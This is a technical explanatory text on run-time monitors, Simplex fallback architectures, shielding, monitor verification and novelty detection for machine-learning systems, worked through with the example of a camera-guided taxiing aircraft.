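*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems in general by having developers give a quantitative safety guarantee based on three parts.

The first is a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the taxiing aircraft, this would include the equations of motion and a model of the camera's images. The second is a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model, such as staying within 8 metres. The third is a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, in a form that others can check.

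Each part depends on an assumption that could be false. The specification is easy to write for the aircraft, but nobody has a formula for "causes no serious harm" that covers a general-purpose assistant. The verifier has to handle very large networks, which existing methods cannot do. The world model has to include everything that could lead to harm, because a proof can be correct for an incomplete model even when the real system is dangerous.

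Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative because keeping faults out of a system requires a strong understanding of its context and requirements, and a way to show that the design meets them. They consider both infeasible at present for systems based on machine learning, so they prefer to guard the network with simpler components. They add that, even in conventional engineering, identifying what the design assumes about its environment is often the hardest and most error-prone task.

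Proponents of guaranteed safety reply that the guarantee can be probabilistic, and that a world model can use conservative assumptions where knowledge is incomplete. They also argue that developers need not verify the whole network if they can verify the plans or programs it produces, and that AI can do much of the work of writing models and proofs.

ScenicProver partly supports the last point. Its developers spent significant time writing the proofs for the braking system by hand, but the coding agent Claude Code wrote those for the similarly complex drone system in a few minutes. Lean checked the results, so nobody had to trust the agent. But Lean can't check whether the drone's simulated sensor errors resemble real ones. Broadening the world model doesn't fully solve this problem for perception. A model broad enough to include every real picture of a taxiway would probably include some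 that the network gets badly wrong, and the verifier would then find counterexamples instead of a proof.

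## Building a run-time monitor and its fallback

A contract for the taxiing aircraft guarantees safety only while the network's estimates stay within a stated error. Nobody can prove that they always will, so engineers can add a run-time monitor that checks the estimates, or the aircraft's position, while the aircraft moves. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such a check has to work only in the circumstances that arise, while a proof has to cover every possible circumstance. But the monitor has to detect problems early, and the aircraft needs a safer fallback.

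### Five design decisions

The designer starts with the property to protect, which here is that the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centreline, and then chooses a signal to measure. TaxiNet's own estimate is a poor choice, because an estimate that is 4 metres too low would hide the drift from the monitor as well as from the controller. A satellite position compared with a surveyed map of the taxiway is better. The designer then sets the alarm threshold, the response (such as braking) and the deadline for the response to take effect. The designer has to choose these settings together, because a slow response needs an early alarm.

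### When the alarm has to come

Suppose the aircraft is rolling at 10 metres per second. The brakes take hold 0.5 seconds after it crosses the threshold and slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 10 × 0.5 + 100 ÷ 10 = 15 metres.

If the aircraft is pointing 5 degrees away from the centreline, it moves another 15 × sin 5° = 1.3 metres sideways before it stops. To keep it within an 8-metre limit, the alarm must come by the time it is 6.7 metres from the centreline. The other rows of the table each change one assumption.

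| Change from the basic case | Stopping distance | Sideways drift | Latest alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 m | 1.3 m | 6.7 m |
| Delay of 1 second | 20 m | 1.7 m | 6.3 m |
| Delay of 2.5 seconds | 35 m | 3.1 m | 4.9 m |
| Wet pavement that halves the braking | 25 m | 2.2 m | 5.8 m |
| Heading error of 15 degrees | 15 m | 3.9 m | 4.1 m |
| Front wheel stuck 5 degrees outwards | 15 m | 3.2 m | 4.8 m |
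| Speed of 5 metres per second | 5 m | 0.4 m | 7.6 m |

The delay depends on the monitor as well as the brakes. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a taxiing aircraft's monitoring software, which typically runs once or ten times a second. If it runs once a second, the aircraft can cross the threshold just after one check and roll 10 metres before the next. The software also tolerates heading estimates beyond 10 degrees for up to 2 seconds, so that a brief glitch doesn't trigger an alarm. This is sensible for the network's outputs, because the controller can absorb a short run of bad estimates, but the same wait on a position alarm would lengthen the delay from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds.

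In the row with the stuck wheel, the fault that caused the drift continues while the aircraft is stopping. With 5 metres between its front and back wheels, it keeps turning and ends up pointing 20 degrees away from the centreline.

A single threshold is therefore too late for some headings, and it also stops an aircraft that is already returning to the centreline. A better monitor predicts where the aircraft would come to rest, and brakes when

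offset + stopping distance × sin(heading error) + largest position error

reaches 8 metres. Even this rule has limits. The requirement for TaxiNet allows heading errors of up to 35 degrees, at which the aircraft would drift 8.6 metres while stopping from 10 metres per second. It would breach the limit even if it started on the centreline. At 5 metres per second the drift is only 2.9 metres, so a designer who wants to allow such headings has to restrict the speed.

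### What a monitor can observe

A monitor of the physical state, such as the position monitor, checks the safety property directly. It can detect drift from any cause, including causes nobody foresaw, but only once the aircraft is moving towards danger.

An operational-domain monitor can act earlier, by checking that conditions are still ones engineers have evidence for. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes monitors that keep a system within its safe operating environment. The version of the taxiing system that He and colleagues tested performed satisfactorily only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., so checking the time would exclude many of the failures. But a clock can't detect dark cloud at 11 a.m., and their monitor also receives measurements of the picture's brightness and contrast.

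Other monitors look for unusual inputs. In the same study, a conventional algorithm finds areas of the picture that are blocked, for example by dirt on the lens. Software then compares their positions with a map of the areas where dirt harmed the network's performance in simulation, because an aircraft that stopped for every speck would stop far too often. The sensitive areas depend on how developers trained the network, so engineers would have to redraw the map after retraining.

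The last group uses signals from the network itself. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) includes patterns of internal activity linked to poor performance or low confidence, as well as outputs that are out of range or inconsistent. For example, an aircraft pointing 5 degrees off line at 10 metres per second moves sideways by 0.9 metres in a second, so if the estimated offset jumps by 4 metres in that time, at least one estimate is wrong. Developers can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee of safety. A monitor that relies on a network's confidence can miss errors the network makes with high confidence.

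### The Simplex architecture and its guarantee

A Simplex architecture consists of a capable but unverified controller, a simpler, verified fallback, and a switch between them. On the taxiing aircraft, TaxiNet and its steering controller do the normal work, and the fallback applies the brakes. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the design for control systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents it as a way to limit the authority of a learned controller without verifying that controller.

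The switch has to act while recovery is still possible, so engineers work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe. In the basic case above, an aircraft that is 7 metres out and pointing 5 degrees further out is inside the 8-metre limit but isn't recoverable, because it would come to rest at 8.3 metres. At each step, the switch checks every state the vehicle could reach before the next chance to intervene. If all of them are recoverable, the network keeps control; otherwise the fallback takes over.

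The guarantee is a conditional theorem. The vehicle never becomes unsafe, whatever the network does, provided that:

1. The vehicle starts in a recoverable state.
2. The sensors measure its state correctly, to within an error that the calculation allows for.
3. The switch makes the right decision, and the fallback takes over within the assumed delay.
4. The fallback works from every state in which the switch might occur, and the brakes and other machinery obey it.
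5. The real vehicle moves as the model predicts, on the pavement and in the wind it actually meets.

The proof is by induction on the steps. The first state is recoverable by premise 1. If the current state is recoverable and the network keeps control, premises 2, 3 and 5 imply that the next state is recoverable too. If the switch acts, premises 4 and 5 imply that the fallback keeps the vehicle safe. Therefore, no sequence of steps leads to an unsafe state.

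None of the premises concerns the network, so developers can retrain it without invalidating the proof. They then need evidence for the premises instead of evidence about the network. Ice can make the fifth premise false by lengthening the stopping distance. A satellite signal that reflects off a terminal building can make the second false by shifting the measured position.

The recoverable region is also hard to calculate for anything more complicated than braking in a straight line. If it is too large, the guarantee fails, and if it is too small, the fallback takes over when there is no danger. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), some designs work out algebraic switching conditions in advance, so little is computed during operation, while others construct the proof on demand. Some designs reduce needless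 caution by replacing the single fallback with several layers, so that an aircraft, for example, could slow down before it has to stop.

Stopping may itself be dangerous, since an aircraft that halts on an active runway blocks the next one to land. He and colleagues list possible fallbacks, from stopping and contacting a remote operator to dead reckoning, which estimates position from earlier measurements of speed and direction. Dead reckoning might let the aircraft clear the runway before stopping, but its errors grow with time, so engineers would have to show how long it stays accurate enough.

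### The taxiing demonstration of 2020

Engineers at the avionics company Collins Aerospace built such an architecture on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal. They followed ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. Cofer describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's sideways position without using the neural network.

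The preferred monitor adds up satellite measurements of velocity. The second uses conventional edge and pattern detection to find the centreline in camera pictures, and its estimate can also correct the satellite estimate. The third adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors, and takes over only if neither of the others is available. It comes last because its errors build up over time. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured acceleration makes the position wrong by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 4.5 metres after 30.

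A selector continually chooses the estimate with the highest confidence and passes it to a contingency manager, which commands the aircraft to run normally, run slowly or halt. Slowing from 10 to 5 metres per second cuts the stopping distance in the earlier example from 15 metres to 5. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise, so the aircraft stops less often on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, and helps determine when the aircraft may resume after an intervention. The engineers generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness.

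*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) reports tests with two versions of the network, deliberately trained badly to provoke failures. One learned only from morning pictures and then taxied the aircraft at 4 p.m., and the other learned only from afternoon pictures and taxied at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The paper concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the learned component. The tests support this for the defects tried, but estimating how often the monitors would miss a dangerous drift takes many more runs, under conditions that also degrade the monitors.

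The camera-based monitor and the network both need a visible centreline, so both may fail at a crossing that hides the markings, as Boeing's network did. The satellite estimate doesn't depend on the markings, which is why the choice of three monitors matters in such conditions. Cofer also questions whether engineers can always define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They can for keeping to a surveyed line, but that is unusually simple to monitor.

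### Guards with and without learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby use "guard" to mean a component that checks the system and intervenes. They distinguish guards that need no machine learning, which engineers can assure by conventional methods, from guards that depend on learned perception.

A geofence belongs to the first group. An unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a stated block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can check that, and a conventional guidance system can turn the aircraft back. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the example of automatic ground collision avoidance, in which a human pilot flies the aircraft and a system without machine learning takes over when necessary to avoid hitting the ground. The same arrangement could guard a neural network flying in place of the pilot. Designers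 can sometimes change the task so that such a guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an automated shuttle bus an isolated track, so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception of other traffic.

On an ordinary road, a guard has to locate pedestrians and vehicles, and no map shows where they will be. If it gets their positions from the car's learned perception system, it can check the planned action correctly and still approve one that hits a person the system missed. The taxiing aircraft has the same problem if it must also avoid baggage trucks.

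Automatic emergency braking is a compromise because it can work from simple obstacle detection but covers only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million human-driver accidents into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which existing emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Emergency braking also constrains the driving system. If the learned planner classifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and decides to drive over it, the emergency system will detect an obstruction and brake hard.

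They therefore recommend layers, as in nuclear power stations, where a limitation system is designed to keep the plant running safely so that the shutdown system doesn't have to act. In a car, a second learned system could change lanes to avoid the box. This would make emergency stops rarer, though the safety argument would rely little on it. They also suggest several conventional guards, each suited to a narrow set of conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on highways. Another component would have to recognise the conditions and select the right guard, and engineers would have to assure that component as well.

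A guard can sometimes avoid learned perception because its task is easier. For example, it can brake for an obstacle without classifying it. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never established her path.

### Letting a guard use one learned output

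Perception Simplex, an earlier design from Bansal's group, works on this principle. A lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm groups the measurements into obstacles. Engineers can prove that it will detect any obstacle whose height *y* at distance *x* satisfies

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. From this they calculate a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the guard has no information about lanes, so it may also brake to a halt for a car parked harmlessly in the next one.

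In Synergistic Simplex, the guard also uses the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those further away. Safety-critical designs normally forbid using unverified information in this way. Bansal and colleagues prove that doing so preserves the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither feeds into the other. If only the learned obstacle detector fails, the guard still prevents the collision.

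The theorem assumes that the guard's check never approves an unsafe action, that a safe action is always available, and that the system stays within the conditions for which engineers verified it. The application to cars also assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles don't move. The guarantee still holds for obstacles moving away from the car, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

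The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each system and scenario. They made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle by replaying the driving commands it had given on an empty road.

| System | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driving system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
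| With Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither guarded car completed the route when the obstacle was in its lane, because each run ended once the car braked to a halt. In a separate simulator, the guard could also send the obstacle's position to a planner able to change the route, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

The gain in usefulness is large. The evidence for safety comes mostly from the theorem, since ten runs without a collision only put an upper bound of about 26 per cent on the failure probability. The weak point is the assumption that lane estimation and obstacle detection fail independently. In the simulated car, one network produced both outputs from the same sensors, so glare could plausibly spoil both at once. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the new design is riskier than the old one if both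 fail, and that neither design's guarantee covers that case. The experiment didn't test it either, because replaying recorded commands made the system miss obstacles without disturbing its lane estimates.

### Monitors written in temporal logic

Many properties concern a sequence of events rather than a single moment. Temporal logic expresses them with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A monitor for a taxiing aircraft might check that, whenever the heading error exceeds 10 degrees, it falls to 8 degrees or less within 9 seconds. Software can check such a formula as each measurement arrives.

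The duration in the formula needs to be chosen as carefully as the distance threshold. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft that holds a heading error of 10 degrees for 9 seconds moves 7.8 metres sideways, so this rule could give its first alarm when the aircraft is almost at the limit.

The formula also needs quantities such as heading, which a robot that works directly from pictures may not have. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces these quantities with distances between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from a picture, and similar scenes tend to have similar lists. To define "the gripper is not holding the object", an engineer supplies reference pictures of an empty gripper. The statement counts as true while the current picture's embedding is within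 a threshold distance of a reference picture's embedding.

In one example, the threshold is 0.409 and the distances in four successive pictures are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth distance exceeds the threshold, so a rule that the gripper must always be empty fails at the fourth picture, in which the robot has grasped the object.

Kapoor and colleagues compared the monitors with the true state of each system using the F1 score, which combines the share of real events detected with the share of detections that were correct, and equals 1 for a perfect monitor. The monitors scored 0.80 to 0.85 for a simulated vehicle that had to reach some places and avoid others. They averaged 0.817 over three simulated robot-arm tasks, slightly above the 0.790 of the best existing method, but scored only 0.593 on the hardest task, sorting blocks. On recordings of real robots, the monitors averaged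 0.813, compared with 0.390 for a general vision-language model, and correctly identified the order of the steps in four of five recordings.

The engineer can choose a threshold that misses fewer events but raises more false alarms. In the vehicle test, a threshold from conformal prediction increased the share of real arrivals detected from 83 to 93 per cent, but reduced the share of detections that were correct from 87 to 79 per cent.

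These monitors let engineers state requirements they could not otherwise write down, which is useful for tracking a robot's progress. They are far too unreliable to be the only protection against a serious failure. The monitors also rely on learned perception themselves, and Kapoor and colleagues note that they perform worse when the network gives similar embeddings to situations that must be distinguished to apply the rule.

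### Shielding

A shield intervenes in individual actions rather than permanently handing control to a fallback controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield can sit before the learned controller and give it a list of safe actions to choose from. It can also sit after the controller, where it checks each chosen action and replaces only the unsafe ones. In both cases, engineers need a simplified model of the environment to work out which actions are safe.

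Suppose the taxiing aircraft can steer left, steer right or go straight. If it is near the left-hand limit, the shield blocks a left turn, and the controller chooses between the other two actions. This disrupts the journey less than braking, but the shield needs to know the aircraft's position. If that position comes from TaxiNet and is wrong, the shield may permit a left turn when it should block it.

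*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* replaces a single position estimate with a set of possible positions. Conformal prediction makes the set large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe from every position in the set. If the set includes both "near the left limit" and "near the centre", the shield blocks a left turn. Sometimes no action is safe from every position in the set, so the shield still needs a fallback, which is either to stop the aircraft or to return control to a pilot.

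Even with perfect perception, small risks add up over successive steps. The same paper proves that if the aircraft starts safe and never gets stuck, and each permitted action carries a risk of at most λ, the risk over *n* steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^*n*. With λ at one in 1,000, this bound reaches 45 per cent after 600 steps.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out a further problem with conformal sets. The guarantee for these sets assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the calibration pictures, but a different controller, or a shield that changes the aircraft's actions, can take the aircraft to different positions. Scarbro and Mangal estimate the network's error rates separately for each position, so the estimates don't depend on how often the aircraft is there, and give each rate a confidence interval. During operation,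 their shield combines these intervals with the sequence of past actions and the network's position estimates to bound the probability of each possible position.

For example, the probability that the aircraft is at the left limit might lie between 2 and 15 per cent. If a left turn is unsafe only there, the probability that it is safe lies between 85 and 98 per cent. A shield that requires at least 90 per cent blocks the turn because the lower bound is only 85 per cent.

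The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps and holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. A change in lighting that pushed the rates outside those intervals would invalidate the guarantee. In four simulated problems, including taxiing, the shield and its variants were safer than existing methods. The version with the guarantee needed too much computation for the largest models, and the faster version, which samples possible positions, has no guarantee.

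### Verifying the monitor's own code

A Simplex guarantee depends on the switch being programmed correctly. Monitors are usually small enough to verify with methods that are impractical on a large network. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to verify monitors written in Copilot, a specialised language that NASA uses for experimental vehicles. An engineer writes the property to be monitored in Copilot, and a compiler turns it into a C program that runs on the vehicle.

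Their tool, CopilotVerifier, proves that the two versions behave identically. It first shows that they start in matching states. It then assumes that their states match at some step, gives both the same arbitrary input, and proves that they raise the same alarms and reach matching states again. By induction, they match for any sequence of inputs. For a thermostat that averages its last five temperature readings, an automatic solver checks the 44 smaller goals that make up the proof.

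The work exposed several bugs in the compiler. In one, a function that should return 0 for an input of zero returned 1 in the C version. The team built the tool in just under a year, and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center have used it for monitors flown on drones. Those monitors warned before dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite signal.

The proof covers only a version of the program compiled with little optimisation, so users who deploy a faster version depend on the C compiler to preserve its behaviour. The tool also relies on the alarm-response code not corrupting the monitor's memory. For the taxiing aircraft, engineers would have to verify the braking command separately and measure how long it takes.

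The proof also doesn't establish that the engineer wrote down the right property. A formula from He and colleagues is meant to raise an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds. It requires the heading error to stay above 10 degrees until, within 9 seconds, it is 8 degrees or less. An error of 9 degrees meets neither condition, so it immediately violates the formula as printed. CopilotVerifier could prove that a C program implements such a formula exactly, and the program would still raise an alarm every time the heading error passed through 9 degrees.

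## Measuring what a run-time monitor misses

A monitor can match its specification exactly and still miss dangerous errors, or stop the aircraft so often that nobody would use it. The share of errors detected is a poor summary of a monitor because it leaves out false alarms and how rare the errors are.

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful operation lost. If every input counts separately, they are simple proportions:

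safety gain = (network wrong, alarm raised) ÷ all inputs

residual hazard = (network wrong, no alarm) ÷ all inputs

availability cost = (network right, alarm raised) ÷ all inputs

The first two add up to the network's error rate.

For the taxiing aircraft, whole runs are a better unit than single pictures, because one bad estimate may do no harm and a correct alarm may come too late. Engineers can simulate the same 1,000 runs with and without the monitor. If the aircraft strays beyond 8 metres in 40 runs without it and in 6 of those runs with it, the safety gain is 3.4 per cent and the residual hazard is 0.6 per cent. If the monitor also halts the aircraft in 150 runs that would have gone well, the availability cost is 15 per cent. Engineers should also look for runs that fail only with the monitor, for instance because hard braking causes a skid.

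### Why nearly all alarms can be false

Suppose a network processes 10 frames (pictures) a second and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong. In an hour it processes 36,000 frames and makes 3.6 errors on average. A monitor raises an alarm on 99 per cent of the wrong frames and 1 per cent of the right ones.

| Frames per hour | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong: 3.6 | 3.564 | 0.036 |
| Network right: 35,996 | 360 | 35,636 |

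The monitor cuts undetected errors a hundredfold, to one every 28 hours. But it raises about 364 alarms an hour, only 1 per cent of them for real errors, so an aircraft that stopped at every alarm would stop about every ten seconds.

Improving the network lowers the share of alarms that are real. With one error in 100,000 frames, the same monitor still raises 360 false alarms an hour, and only one alarm in 1,000 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor's false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the network's error rate.

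The 99 per cent detection rate also needs evidence, which has to come from the network's own errors in service, not from errors that testers made up. By the rule of three, detecting all of 299 independent errors supports a detection rate of 99 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. At 3.6 errors an hour, collecting that many takes 83 hours, or much longer if the errors come in bursts. Someone also has to establish which estimates were wrong. For a taxiing aircraft, the estimates can be checked against a surveyed position, but Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, note that correct answers are often unavailable during operation. Operators then watch for changes in the data instead, but this can't give a detection rate.

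### Filtering over several frames

A simple way to reduce false alarms is to act only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms on successive frames are independent, three in a row have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and the rate falls from 360 false alarms an hour to 0.036. For an error that lasts three frames, the chance of detecting all three is 0.99³, or 97 per cent. Errors that last only one or two frames go undetected, which is acceptable if the controller can tolerate them.

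Waiting for the third frame adds 0.2 seconds, during which an aircraft moving at 10 metres per second rolls 2 metres. If it is pointing 5 degrees off line, it drifts 17 centimetres sideways, so the alarm threshold has to move inwards by 17 centimetres.

However, false alarms on successive frames are rarely independent, because whatever triggers one, such as a tyre mark, is usually still in view a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 false alarms then form about 36 runs. Of these, 29 last at least three frames and pass the filter, giving an hourly false-alarm rate 800 times what the independent calculation predicts. Engineers therefore have to measure the filtered false-alarm rate on continuous recordings.

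Cumulative-sum filtering is more flexible than counting alarms. At each step it updates a running total,

new total = max(0, old total + score − usual score − slack),

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Take a usual score of 1, a slack of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. A lasting rise in the score to 3 adds 1.5 per frame and triggers an alarm on the fourth frame. A single score of 6 adds 4.5, which isn't enough, and the total then drains away.

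*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tests eight detectors, including this filter, on a simulated lunar lander with a learned controller. It describes the filter as better suited to sustained changes than to brief ones. Several detectors identified corrupted sensor readings accurately, but delayed readings and changes in how the craft responded to commands remained difficult to detect. Delayed readings are plausibly difficult because their values are normal and only their timing is wrong.

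### Why nobody can certify novelty detection in advance

A novelty detector is a monitor that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. Most such detectors compare the network's internal values for the new input with its values for familiar ones, which works only if the new input changes those values. According to the National Academies, networks learn to represent only the aspects of a picture that their training task requires. TaxiNet learned to estimate offset and heading, so a fuel hose lying across the taxiway may hardly change its internal values. If so, the detector will miss the hose whatever alarm threshold is chosen.

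Two lines of research try to recover the missing information. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors which rely only on familiar features consistently miss objects that are novel in other features, and reduces these misses by also scoring whatever the familiar features leave unexplained. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out that training gives some features small weights, which help separate the known classes from each other but suppress information that could distinguish them from unknown ones. Their detector uses the features both before and after this suppression. It performed better than earlier methods, but it can't use a feature that the network never computes.

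Testing can't settle the matter either. Engineers can hold back some kinds of object during development and measure how many the detector finds, or vary the number of kinds used in training and extrapolate the trend. The National Academies point out that both estimates assume the known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before the system enters service. It is also hard to keep a collection of novelties, because engineers who have pictures of a new object will usually want to train on them, after which the object is no longer new to the system.

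### How detectors did in 2026

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen new input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50 per cent.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much a detector's performance depends on the choice of known novelties. They fitted detectors using several collections of unfamiliar images, then tested them on new images from a collection used in fitting and on images from a collection that was not. The table gives average AUROC over 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six types of network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs.

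| Detector | ImageNet, known collection | ImageNet, unseen collection | CIFAR-100, known collection | CIFAR-100, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, nothing fitted | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary measurements | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Linear fit to all the internal features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that performed best on known image collections did worse on unseen ones than a formula with no fitting. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular collections. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not cause this problem. An assessor should therefore ask whether developers held back entire kinds of novel image for testing, or only some images of each kind.

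The difficulty of the new objects matters just as much. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on one strong image classifier, with each detector set to reject 5 per cent of familiar images. The best detector for each collection of new images missed from 1.2 per cent of them, in a collection of plants, to 65.0 per cent, in the paper's own collection. That collection contains 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that people had originally given one of its thousand labels but that show something else, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled as an electric ray.

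This collection is deliberately hard, since every picture in it had already misled a person. Even the easier results look poor at video frame rates. On one collection of general photographs, the best detector had an AUROC of 98.8 per cent and missed 5.8 per cent of the new images, but at 10 frames a second, rejecting 5 per cent of familiar frames means 1,800 false alarms an hour.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested detectors that use models trained to match pictures to words, and that reject a picture if it fits names outside the known classes better than names inside them. When a language model supplied about 19,600 outside names, the best detector missed 51.3 per cent. When the researchers supplied the 522 correct names, it missed only 6.0 per cent. The model therefore had the features needed to tell the objects apart. A broadly trained model may ease the problem of missing features, but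 the developers lacked a list of the objects that would turn up.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Besides bounding the errors in TaxiNet's estimates, conformal prediction can set the threshold of a novelty detector. Engineers compare each new input's strangeness score with the scores of a calibration set, which consists of examples that they didn't use in training. For *n* calibration scores, the new input's p-value is

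*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (*n* + 1).

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever *p* is at most 0.01 gives a false alarm on at most 1 per cent of familiar inputs.

The proof assumes only that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Given 999 calibration scores, a new score is then equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 1 per cent chance of being among the top ten.

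For a novelty detector, the guarantee limits false alarms on familiar inputs but not misses, so even a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it. When engineers instead use the method to put a margin around TaxiNet's estimates, the guarantee limits how often the true offset falls outside the margin.

In both uses, the 1 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets and over conditions. With 999 examples, the true rate for a particular calibration set will usually lie between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. The rate can also vary between conditions. If 95 per cent of pictures are taken in daytime, with a rate of 0.5 per cent, and 5 per cent at dusk, with a rate of 10.5 per cent, the average is exactly 1 per cent, but the rate for an aircraft that taxies only at dusk is 10.5 per cent.

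Any distribution shift breaks exchangeability, whether it comes from a new airport, a dirty lens or a changed controller. Successive video frames also break exchangeability because they resemble each other. Retraining changes the scores, so engineers have to calibrate again.

Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* applies the method to streams of pictures. One version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. The network makes larger errors when it rebuilds unfamiliar pictures, so the monitor uses the rebuilding error as the score. The monitor then multiplies the evidence from several p-values. In a simplified form, each p-value contributes a factor of ½ ÷ √*p*. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, one of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and three in a row of 0.01 bring it to 125. For independent familiar pictures,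 the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent.

That bound no longer holds when frames are correlated. One familiar picture in 20 has a p-value of 0.05 or less, and a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the product by 2.24. If a harmless but unusual patch of pavement keeps the p-value at 0.05 for six frames, the product reaches 125. Koutsoukos reduces this effect by using only a short window of recent frames, and acknowledges that the p-values in it may not be independent.

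In a test on Boeing's airport pictures, Koutsoukos trained the detector on aircraft and ground vehicles and treated people as the unknown class. The AUROC was about 85 per cent, so a person on a taxiway would have scored as less unusual than an ordinary aircraft or vehicle in about one comparison in seven.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of monitor on the task of finding the runway in a picture taken during landing. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 other runways. A detection counted as correct only if it closely overlapped the true runway. The detector got 20.2 per cent of the test pictures wrong.

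The operational-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a standard landing approach, for example that the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away. The input monitor measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are), and rejects pictures with values that were extreme or absent in training. The internal monitor records the ranges of values in the network's last layer during correct detections, and rejects detections with values outside those ranges.

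The last column below is a calculation from their results. It gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of pictures at random.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operational domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
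| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

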